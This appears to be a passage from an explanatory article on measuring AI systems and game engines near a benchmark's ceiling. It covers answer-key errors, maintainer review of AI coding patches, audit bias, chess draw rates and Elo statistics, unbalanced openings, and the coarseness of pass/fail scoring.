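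The best system passed some of the broken tasks, so subtracting 30% from 100% does not give the noise ceiling. It passed 587 tasks, a score of 80.3%. Only 531 tasks were not on the agents' list of broken ones, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that were. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 of 249. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if the best system passed every task the engineers put in that group, it also passed at least about 36 that they said had other faults, whether by a good guess, by following conventions in the surrounding code, or from memory.

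### Would a maintainer accept the passing solutions?

OpenAI started both audits mainly from problems that models failed, which is a poor way to find false passes. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at solutions that had passed. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

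Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect answer key. To measure the noise in them, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24.2 points lower than their scores on the software tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

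Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and those are false passes by any standard. The maintainers rejected others for poor style, and passing those is a fault in the benchmark only if its score is supposed to measure code that a project would accept. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of passing review.

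The study also gives a reason to doubt near-ties on the software tests. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60, 61 and 63 passing patches in the review, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. The tests did not measure that difference, which would matter to a buyer who has to maintain the code.

METR found few false failures. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI also checked whether the tests would fail a correct patch, while METR checked whether patches that had failed were correct. Many patches that fail an unfair test are also wrong, so METR could find few valid patches even if many tests were unfair.

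### Faulty keys in mathematics and physics

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Its developer, the research group Epoch AI, greatly underestimated the errors in its answer key. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumes 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

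The effect of such errors depends on how strong the systems are. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. If the old key rejected the right answer to all 19, the noise ceiling was 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% under that key, and a ceiling is easy to overlook when the best score is that far below it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, which would have been almost impossible under a 62% ceiling. To find out how much of the rise came from the better model and how much from the better key, someone would have to re-score the old model's answers with the new key.

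FrontierMath results can also be checked for signs of memorised answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to most of the problems, but Epoch holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was significant, so there is no clear sign of memorisation, though the held-back sets are small.

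On one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Whether this is a false pass depends on what the score is meant to measure. A mathematician who wants a research assistant would be pleased with the solution, but it is weaker evidence of the model's ability to derive the result unaided.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research calculations contributed by physicists, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. The initial grading marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When consulted, the physicists who had contributed those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. Its final score, with web search and other tools, was 49 out of 50. With only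 50 problems, each error in the answer key lowers a correct system's score by two percentage points.

The remaining failure is also on a questionable item. The task is to find an equation that produces a given curve. No system solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution plays on the wording of the prompt. After the final runs, they also found two prompts that did not fully specify a convention, and they allowed for the conventions the systems had used. That is a fair correction, but it makes the key partly dependent on the answers it is used to grade.

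Even with a good answer key, the test hardly separates the two best systems. Astra solved all 46 problems that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, plus three more, which gives an exact p-value of 0.25. Opus missed one of those three because it kept hitting its output limit. Each system also had only one full run.

A strong system's remaining failures are sometimes real mistakes rather than errors in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks and checked the remaining errors by hand. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, it reduced the average only from 20.5 to 19.5, so nearly all of those failures were real.

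Their results for GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, show that a faulty answer key can hide differences between models. They removed 26 bad questions out of 300 and relabelled one. On the remaining 274, the models made between 1 and 19 errors. Many developers had treated the benchmark as saturated, but some models still failed several times as often as others.

### Does auditing only the failures inflate scores?

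Auditors usually start with items that strong systems fail, because errors in the answer key are concentrated there. In the 1,000-item example, A fails about 40 items, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. A random sample of 40 items would contain about one such error.

The objection to this method is that it can only raise the audited system's score. Fixing a false failure turns a fail into a pass, while any false passes stay in place. In the example, the outcome depends on whose failures the auditors inspect:

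| Answer key | System A | System B | Faultless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| Corrected after auditing B's failures only | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Corrected after auditing both systems' failures | 99.0% | 97.1% | 100% |

Auditing only System B's failures finds 20 of the 30 errors in the answer key. It misses the ten items where B gave the same wrong answer as the key. Correcting the 20 errors raises both scores by two points, so B keeps its undeserved lead. System A was marked wrong on those ten items, so auditing its failures as well finds the remaining errors and puts the systems in the right order.

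Vendrow and colleagues used this wider rule, inspecting every item that at least one of several models failed. They acknowledge that it still misses faulty items where every model's answer matches the key. Those items inflate all the scores equally, so they can't change the ranking, but they make the systems look more reliable than they are.

The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues used two designs, so it allows a partial test of the objection. For four benchmarks, physicists reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate set of runs. They blamed the question or its reference answer for 143 of these failures, the grader for 95 and the model for 12. They then dropped the faulty questions.

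Dropping questions that a system failed raises its score automatically. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, the audit removed 86 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the system had always failed those 86, removing them would have raised its score to 82.3%. The increase is therefore no evidence that the questions were faulty, and the only evidence that they were is the physicists' judgement.

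For the other two benchmarks, experts reviewed every question in the audited set, whether or not a model had passed it. One of these benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark, has 50 questions on condensed matter physics. The experts found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The three leading models' scores rose by 26 to 32 points, so reviewing only failed questions cannot fully explain why scores rise. Some of the increase may still be artificial, since a repair that spells out a missing assumption can also make a question easier.

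CMT-Benchmark also shows that auditing only the questions a model fails can miss many faults. GPT-5.6-Sol failed all four attempts on only 14 of the 50 questions, so an audit of those alone would have found at most 14 of the 30 faulty questions.

The objection matters more when a wrong answer can easily pass. In physics problems with exact answers, a flawed derivation rarely produces the right expression. In multiple-choice tests, guessing is enough to pass some items, and in coding, METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. So a coding audit that looks only at failures will probably overstate scores by a lot.

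### Auditing a comparison

A full audit takes a lot of work. The second audit of SWE-bench Verified had at least six reviewers for each of 138 problems, which adds up to more than 800 reviews, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro took about 1,400. Someone comparing two systems can start with far fewer reviews.

The first items to check are those that one system passed and the other failed, because they alone determine the result of a paired test. Suppose A passes 12 items that B fails, and B passes 7 that A fails. If the key is wrong on three of A's 12 and B had the right answers, B leads 10 to 9. Checking all 19 items takes much less work than auditing 500.

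The next items to check are those that both systems failed, since one of the systems may have been right. After that, a random sample of the items that both passed is worth checking, in case one system's solution was incomplete or memorised. The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. Even if 100 sampled passes contain no false ones, the true share of false passes could still be about 3%, which is larger than many leads near the ceiling.

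A benchmark can also inherit errors from older tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their items, sometimes across many variants. An auditor should therefore check whether anyone has published corrections to the source benchmark.

Reviewers should correct the answer key without knowing which system will benefit. Ideally, they work out their own answer before seeing the stored one, then judge the systems' answers with the names removed. For CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. But for the 250 failed questions, the reviewers also had the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have biased them towards excusing the model.

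One reviewer per item is not enough when the lead is small. Two physicists independently reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56. They disagreed about whether the model had made an error in 22 of those cases, and only about whether to blame the question or the grader in the other 34. A third review settled each dispute. With this much disagreement, a lead of one or two items can depend on who reviews the questions.

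Before they see any new scores, the auditors also need to set a rule for when to repair an item and when to drop it. Dropping items can change the mix of topics and difficulty. Repairing them preserves the mix but can introduce new faults, especially when a language model does the repairs. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an attempt to repair questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

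Finally, the auditors need to rescore every system with the corrected key, including those whose failures did not prompt the audit. They can regrade the old responses if only the stored answers changed, but they have to run the systems again if they changed the prompts.

Correcting a benchmark often leaves the leader in place but reorders the systems behind it. When *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the top three kept their ranks, but some systems in the middle moved by up to eight places. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of engineering calculations for hypersonic vehicles, had the same leader after cleaning, but GPT-5.1 and GLM-5 swapped places. Removing items at random can also reorder closely ranked systems, so a fair check compares the new order with the orders that result from randomly removing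 the same number of items.

An audit changed the results much more on PHYBench, a set of physics problems of up to olympiad difficulty. Under the original rule-based grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader and dropped 13 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol came first with 90.2%, ahead of Gemini with 89.9% and Fable with 87.6%. The old ranking was unreliable, but the new one does not establish a winner, because GPT-5.6-Sol leads Gemini by one successful attempt out of 348 and the audit removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

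## Games: draws and ratings between near-perfect players

When both sides play almost perfectly, most games end in draws, and a results table full of draws hides differences in skill just as a column of 100% exam marks does. This happens even though a chess player, unlike an exam candidate, has no maximum score, since a stronger opponent may always appear. Chess is the best-documented case because volunteers have run matches between chess programs, known as engines, for decades.

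Most chess ratings descend from the system that Arpad Elo introduced in the late 1950s. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Elo formula is the Rasch curve with an opponent in place of an item, and one logit is about 174 Elo points. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Players gain points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose points when they score less.

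Real results can drift away from the formula's predictions. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the world chess federation (FIDE), cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which results did not match FIDE's official table. FIDE compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024 to bring results back in line with the table.

### Why strong players draw

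Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If so, a player loses only by making a mistake big enough to turn a drawn position into a lost one, and smaller inaccuracies don't change the result. Such mistakes become rarer as both players get stronger. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) puts the draw rate at 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top engines. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were draws.

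Top players are also closer together in strength, which could explain some of those draws. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by having one engine play itself at three strength settings, so the two sides were always equally strong. The draw rate still rose from 1.1% at the weakest setting to 12.8% and then 16.2%. White's win rate fell from 51.0% to 42.4% over the same range, so tracking only wins would have shown a decline even though the play improved.

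### One match, several ratings

Suppose engine A plays engine B and wins 4% of the games, loses 1% and draws 95%. A's score is 4% plus half of 95%, or 51.5%, and the Elo formula turns that into a lead of about 10 points. If we count only the decisive games, A wins four out of five, which is a lead of about 240 points.

Ten points sounds like a lead that would take thousands of games to confirm. It would if there were no draws, but draws also reduce the noise. A drawn game scores ½, close to the average of 0.515, so results vary much less from game to game than they would if every game scored 0 or 1:

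| | 95% draws | No draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wins / losses | 4% / 1% | 51.5% / 48.5% |
| A's score | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Elo lead | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of one game | 0.111 | 0.500 |
| Games for a lead of 1.96 standard errors | 210 | 4,260 |
| Normalized Elo lead | 47 | 10 |
| Elo lead from decisive games only | 241 | 10 |

The estimate of 210 games is slightly too low because it relies on the bell-curve approximation. In 210 games, A would win about eight and lose about two, and an exact test gives p = 0.11. After 300 games, with 12 wins and 3 losses, the p-value is 0.04.

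Normalized Elo measures how easy a lead is to detect. It divides the advantage by its noise:

normalized Elo = 347 × (score − ½) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of one game's score. The constant makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for close opponents who never draw. Reaching 1.96 standard errors then takes (681 / normalized Elo)² games, whatever the draw rate. *Fishtest Mathematics*, which documents the testing system for Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, explains that tests are set in normalized Elo because their expected length then depends only on the chosen bounds, not on the draw rate or the openings.

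Those tests have no fixed length. After each batch of games, the system compares how well two hypotheses, such as "no gain" and "a gain of 5 points", fit the results so far. It stops the test once one fits sufficiently better than the other. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, works through a test that accepted a change after 4,186 games. Tests of near-equal versions take longer, but stopping early when versions clearly differ saves a lot of computing time.

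### Correspondence chess and Glickman's model

Human players have the same problem in correspondence chess, where a move can take days and players are usually allowed to consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in a draw. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) used an Elo system, and the ratings of its best players stagnated. In 2021 it asked Glickman, a statistician at Harvard, for a replacement system.

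Ordinary Elo treats a draw as half a win and half a loss and has no separate prediction for how often draws occur. Glickman's model has one. If two players have strengths a and b, with an average of m, the chances of a win for the first, a win for the second and a draw are in the proportions

e^a : e^b : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m)

β₀ sets the general level of draws, and β₁ sets how fast draws increase with the players' strength. If β₁ is zero, two equal players draw equally often whether they are beginners or champions.

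In this model, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on a − b, so its ratings are on the same scale as the decisive-games figure in the table above. With the values that Glickman fitted to ICCF results, a player rated 2620 would win 4.9% of games against a player rated 2380, lose 1.2% and draw the rest, almost the same results as between A and B. The ordinary Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player would score 80%, while Glickman's model predicts 52%.

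Glickman fitted the model to 392,658 games that 8,976 players completed between 2016 and early 2022. The fitted draw probability was 0.416 for two players rated 1500 and 0.950 for two rated 2500. The ICCF judged that its members would not accept the resulting ratings. Many players with old ratings of 2400 or more would have risen above 3000, and ratings would have moved too much from one quarter to the next. Draws between top players would have changed their ratings even less than the ICCF wanted.

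The version in use since 2023 has hand-adjusted values that give draw probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 instead. These values make a draw between top players count for more than the data justify, so that ratings move and look familiar. Glickman also had to override a side effect of the model. Because stronger players draw more often, a draw counted as evidence that both players were strong, so two equally rated players could have raised both their ratings by drawing with each other.

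The adjusted system still predicts results well. In a later test period, the player it rated as the underdog won only 14.8% of 5,149 decisive games. But the best-fitting version shows the limit of this approach, because when nearly every game between top players is a draw, another draw provides very little information about which player is better, and no rating formula can supply the missing information.

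### Unbalanced openings, played in pairs

Engine testers therefore start games from positions where one side already has an advantage that puts it near the line between winning and drawing. A small difference in strength can then change the result, for the same reason that an exam item is most informative when a candidate passes it half the time. Each engine plays every opening once with each colour to keep the match fair.

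Kai Laskos tested this idea on a small scale. For Laskos, in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, two versions of Stockfish played thousands of fast games from early endgame positions:

| Starting positions | Wins / losses / draws | Draw rate | Elo lead | Advantage ÷ noise, scored by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 74 / 51 / 2,875 | 95.8% | 2.7 | 0.047 |
| Balanced, White has four times as long | 103 / 69 / 2,828 | 94.3% | 3.9 | 0.060 |
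| Unbalanced | 734 / 634 / 1,632 | 54.4% | 11.6 | 0.098 |

The last column is normalized Elo without the constant. Doubling it cuts the number of games needed to a quarter, so unbalanced positions needed about a quarter as many games as balanced ones. Laskos's own figure is a seventh, because he compared unbalanced positions with balanced games scored one at a time. In a second match, against an older version, he estimated that unbalanced positions needed about a fiftieth as many games, but the balanced results were too noisy to show any difference between the engines, so the true figure could be very different.

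Scoring by pair matters because the two games from one opening are not independent. If the opening strongly favours White, each engine tends to win with White, and the wins cancel out. A tester who treats those wins as unrelated results counts the effect of the opening as noise. Stockfish's testers instead use a pentanomial model, which records one of five scores for each pair (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points) and calculates the noise from those scores. This works like the paired tests for benchmark items, with the opening in place of the item.

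The reduction in variance from scoring by pair depends on the openings. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Laskos, 2019) found a reduction of 9% to 17% with fairly balanced openings. The reduction is much larger with unbalanced openings. In a 50,000-game match listed in Stockfish's *Useful data*, played from openings that favoured one side by about a pawn, the variance by pair was 58% lower than the variance by game. The testers would have needed more than twice as many games to get the same precision by scoring games singly.

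The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) uses unbalanced openings in its upper leagues and in its final, a 100-game match called the Superfinal. Its openings FAQ estimates that without unbalanced openings, close rivals would draw nearly 90% of their games. It argues that a match with 95 draws, three wins and two losses may be decided by luck. Under the exact test, such a result does not show that the winner is stronger, because three wins to two is the most even split possible in five decisive games. TCEC says it aims for 65% to 80% draws in the Superfinal.

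The draw rate has since fallen well below that. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, the Superfinals of Seasons 14 and 16 each had 81 draws, Season 27 had 47, and Season 29, which ended in April 2026, had 36. Stockfish won the Season 29 match by 41 wins to 23. The engines became stronger over these years, so the fall must be due mainly to sharper openings and perhaps to different opponents.

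However, a low draw rate does not necessarily make a match a good test. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the first 50 games of Season 29, of which only 19 were draws. But each engine won once in 11 of the 25 pairs, and both games were drawn in another five. Only the remaining nine pairs separated the engines, and Stockfish won eight of them.

Scoring those games in pairs gives stronger evidence of a difference. Stockfish won 19 games and lost 12, and the exact test on single games gives p = 0.28. It won 8 pairs and lost 1, which gives p = 0.04 because the pair test leaves out 22 decisive games that cancelled each other out. Testers should therefore judge an opening book by its share of decisive pairs, not by its draw rate.

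Pair scores also produce bigger numbers, which can mislead. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports 223 wins, 43 losses and 234 draws for a Stockfish development version tested in September 2026, a lead of 131 Elo. Counting each pair of games as one win, draw or loss gives a lead of 307 "gamepair Elo" from the same games. Both leads are about 22 standard errors, so the larger number reflects a different unit and is not stronger evidence.

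### Do unbalanced openings test the wrong thing?

One objection is that a heavily biased opening makes unequal engines look equal. In a 2018 forum debate, *Drawkiller Openings Project*, Dann Corbit gave the extreme example of an opening where White has already blundered into mate in one. Each engine wins when it has Black, so every pair of games ends 1–1, however much stronger one engine is. Michel Van den Bergh, the mathematician behind normalized Elo, replied that nobody should choose such a large bias. With a moderate bias, the favoured side tries to win, the other side tries to draw, and either may fail.

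Real opening books contain some positions that are too one-sided. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess tested 500 openings from an "unbalanced human openings" (UHO) book that Stockfish's developers use. He had two copies of the same version play each other, with one allowed to search twice as many positions. The stronger copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122, so in about a quarter of the openings it could not win the pair of games. The developers replied that they were monitoring the problem, saw no urgent need to change the book, and would welcome a better one that passed their standard comparison.

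That is reasonable for their purpose. A pair that always ends 1–1 wastes computing time and makes the lead look smaller by pulling the score towards 50%, but it does not favour the wrong engine. This matters more to someone who wants to know the size of the gap. A single pair per opening is also weak evidence that an opening is useless, since a second pair might end differently.

Replacing the book is also risky, because a few hundred games per opening are too few to rank openings that differ slightly. Flick and colleagues simulated ten openings whose true success rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points. With 290 games per opening, the top-ranked opening was truly the best only about 44% of the time.

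The deeper objection is that unbalanced openings test how well an engine holds a bad position or converts a good one, which is a different skill from gaining an advantage in a level game. Laskos himself lists this as a drawback, since developers who test only on unbalanced openings could let their engines get worse at ordinary ones. Engines do seem to differ in how well they handle unbalanced openings. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recalls that the engine Leela had just finished ahead of Stockfish on tiebreak. He still suspected Stockfish would win the final, because it had defended unbalanced openings much better the season before. Stockfish won by 14 games to 8.

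TCEC replies that a champion should play well in a wide variety of positions, and that the usual starting position is just one of thousands. It acknowledges that few engines would choose most of its openings. This is deliberate, especially for engines with neural networks, whose training concentrates on the lines they prefer and gives little attention to the rest. Jeroen Noomen, who selects the Superfinal openings, told Chessdom that risky lines are necessary with engines this strong, even though some turn out to be winnable by only one colour, whichever engine plays it.

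The reply works for finding the more capable engine in general, but less well for someone who wants to know what an upgrade will change in ordinary play. The Stockfish release notes for version 18 report a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, with four times as many game pairs won as lost. A hobby rating list from February 2026, SCCT (2026), rates the two versions at 3803 and 3800, with a margin of 5 points each and 73% draws. Both results can be right, because the first is the best result from direct matches between the two versions, while the second comes from games against a pool of engines, with other openings. A claimed gain in Elo therefore means little without the openings, the opponents and the time limit.

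### Time odds and ratings without draws

Another way to produce decisive games is to give one side more time. In Laskos's endgame matches, giving White four times as much time hardly lowered the draw rate, and he thought the factors of several dozen needed to lower it would be "a bit silly". Time odds are more useful for measuring the gap between two engines. If one engine needs four times as long to score 50% against the other, that factor is a measure of the gap even when games with equal time are nearly all draws.

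Matching an engine against itself, with more time for one side, shows whether it still has room to improve. The chess programmer Ed Schröder ran such matches on rebel13.nl in October 2021. Stockfish 14 with sixteen seconds per move scored 66.8% against Stockfish 14 with one second, so the one-second version was still well short of perfect play.

Schröder also found that a doubling of time gained fewer Elo points for stronger engines. How much the benefit really shrinks depends on the measure. The last three rows below follow from his published scores and draw rates:

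| One second against two seconds | Fruit 2.1 (about 2700) | Stockfish 14 (about 3700) |
|---|---|---|
| Draw rate | 39% | 84% |
| Elo gain | 121 | 38 |
| Normalized Elo gain | 172 | 98 |
| Games for 1.96 standard errors | 16 | 49 |
| Elo gain from decisive games only | about 220 | about 290 |

Measured by ordinary Elo, the stronger engine gains less than a third as much from extra time as the weaker one. If both matches were equally noisy, detecting the smaller gain would take ten times as many games, but it actually takes three times as many. So part of the drop comes from compression and part is a real loss of separation. Counting only decisive games, the stronger engine gains more than the weaker one, but this estimate is rough because the side with more time lost only about 2.5% of the stronger engine's games.

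Testers call ratings from decisive games WILO, for "wins/losses". In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*, opened by Blass (2021), Schröder recalculated a full rating list this way, and Stockfish 13 received a rating of 4,098. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the Komodo engine, noted that Komodo had gained about 350 points on this scale by switching to a neural network. He thought the method's main advantage was that gains do not shrink as the time limit grows.

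Kaufman also saw WILO's main weakness: long games from normal openings leave too few decisive results. If A wins four games out of a hundred, loses one and draws the rest, the 95% interval for its rating lead based on decisive games runs from about −160 to +920 points. WILO also gives the same rating gap to an engine that wins four games in five and loses the other as to one that wins four in a hundred and loses one, though the first is far more useful to anyone who needs to win games. Kaufman's alternative was to give one side a disadvantage and count all draws as wins for that side, so that every game has a winner.

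### Measuring the distance from perfect play

All of these methods compare players with each other, but testers can instead compare each player with a reference that is closer to perfect. In chess, they usually have a strong engine evaluate the position before and after each move and record how much the move lost in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A game of 80 moves then gives dozens of graded results per player instead of a single win, draw or loss.

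A statistical test from the University at Buffalo sorts these losses by size. A loss of 1 to 10 centipawns is a slight error, 11 to 30 a small one, 31 to 70 a medium one and 71 to 150 a large one. The test counts blunders of at least 200 or 400 centipawns separately. Two players who draw every game could still differ in how often they make medium errors, and that difference shows who comes closer to losing.

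Move loss has two weaknesses as a measure of near-perfect players. First, it requires a reference engine that is clearly stronger than the players. When the players are the best engines, the only reference is usually one of them with more time, and it will tend to assign lower losses to engines that evaluate positions as it does. Second, a centipawn has no fixed value. The Stockfish FAQ explains that an evaluation of zero almost always means a draw between equal engines, while a weak opponent might lose even from a better position. The scale can also change between versions. In September 2026 Stockfish's developers adjusted it so that an advantage of 78 centipawns became roughly 100, so losses measured before and after are not comparable.

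Endgame tablebases are databases that record the true result of every position with no more than a handful of pieces on the board. A tester can use them to count how often a player turned a won position into a draw, or a drawn one into a loss, without relying on anyone's judgement. This count covers only the end of the game and ignores weak moves that did not change the result.

Testers can also measure how much a tablebase helps an engine. *Useful data* reports that a tablebase added about 16 Elo to Stockfish versions 7 to 11, but only 2.7 to version 15. For version 17.1, the benefit was too small to detect. In a match of 50,000 games, the copy with a tablebase led the copy without one by 1.3 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. This suggests that recent versions make few endgame mistakes that matter. It does not prove that they play endgames perfectly, because the version 17.1 match started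 from very unbalanced openings, and many games may have been lost before the tablebase could help.

Poker needs a different measure, because chance decides single hands and a good strategy has to be unpredictable. Exploitability is the average amount per game that an opponent could win by knowing a strategy exactly and choosing the best reply to it. A perfect strategy in a fair two-player game has an exploitability of zero.

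Exploitability can separate players who tie, as in this example from rock, paper, scissors. Player A chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, while player B chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Against each other they break even on average, however long they play. But an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.10 points per game from A and 0.25 from B. These are their exploitability scores, and they show that B is easier to beat.

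In full-size poker, calculating the best reply to a strategy is often infeasible, so testers build an opponent to attack it. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. If the attack fails, the strategy may be sound or the opponent may be too weak.

### Beating weaker opponents

A player that never loses may not be good at winning. In rock, paper, scissors, the perfect strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and it breaks even on average against everybody, including someone who always plays rock. A player with a small weakness could win far more against that opponent.

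The same thing happens in games without chance. In noughts and crosses, two players who never make a mistake always draw with each other. Suppose one always opens in a corner and the other in the centre. Only one of the opponent's eight possible replies to the corner opening avoids a forced loss, compared with four of the eight replies to the centre opening. Against someone who replies at random, the corner opener therefore reaches a winning position 87.5% of the time and the centre opener 50%.

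Suppose two near-perfect engines draw every game with each other, but one scores 65% against a weaker engine and the other scores 60%. The direct match implies equal ratings, while the games against the weaker engine imply a gap of nearly 40 points. A single Elo rating for each engine cannot fit both results. Both figures are valid, and the more relevant one depends on the opponents the engines will face.

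Laskos's endgame experiments suggest how much the opponent matters. From almost perfectly level positions, Stockfish beat an engine that played at about the level of a strong amateur 297 times in 1,000 games and lost once. Against an older Stockfish, rated 120 points lower, it won only 8 and lost 4. Laskos concluded that strength itself makes games harder to win. Sven Schüle, another programmer, objected that the two versions might be closer in strength in endgames than in whole games, which is also plausible.

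Neither match compares two near-perfect engines against the same weaker opponents, but that test would be easy to run. The tester should choose opponents that both engines beat about half the time, because against much weaker ones both would win every game and get the same maximum score.

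## Coding: measuring how far a solution exceeds the passing mark

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In one task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test runs the agent's query, times it, and passes it if the time is below a threshold. The score records only whether the query passed, so a query that just beats the threshold counts the same as one that runs ten times faster.

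Chess testers had to look for special openings to get more information out of each game, but coding tests already collect the information and lose it only in the scoring. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published results from eight benchmarks to find out how much such scoring rules hide. They found that one pass/fail bit per task is too coarse to rank agents that are close together and hides every improvement beyond the reference, the human or expert result that sets the passing mark.

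### Gaps smaller than the tests' own errors

On 1 September 2026, the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified spanned 3.6 points, and Dong and colleagues found that they formed a single tie group. Their method could reliably detect a difference of about 6.3 points on this benchmark, but the largest gap between neighbouring entries was 1.4. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and formed three tie groups. Dong and colleagues also found one tie group in the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and two on OSWorld-Verified, where agents operate ordinary computer programs.

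They argue that the leaders have not hit a ceiling, because each solved only 76–80% of the tasks and together they solved 91%. OpenAI's audit weakens that argument because it implied a noise ceiling of about 84%, and some of the 91% may be false passes.

Stronger tests reject many passing solutions. A separate project, SWE-ABS, wrote additional tests for the benchmark, and these rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across the top 30 entries, with a spread of about two points after accounting for sampling noise. Neighbouring entries are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so errors of about two points can easily determine their order.

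Rescoring with the stronger tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not exactly tied. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight, so the reversals are not evidence that the stronger tests corrected the ranking. The order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after rescoring.

The stronger tests helped identify a leading group. Before the correction, 23 of the top 30 entries were in the same tie group as the leader, and afterwards only five were. This result depends on the stronger tests being right, and some of them may reject correct solutions, as some of the benchmark's original tests do.

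### What pass/fail marks hide above the reference

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which the aim is to find as good a solution as possible, not a single right answer. Each program gets a contest score, and the official results average those scores. This allowed Dong and colleagues to ask how the same results would have looked with a pass/fail mark instead.

The passing mark is the median human contestant's score. The top ten of 145 models form three tie groups when ranked by contest score, but only one when ranked by pass/fail. Five models pass 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and pass/fail scoring doesn't measure by how much.

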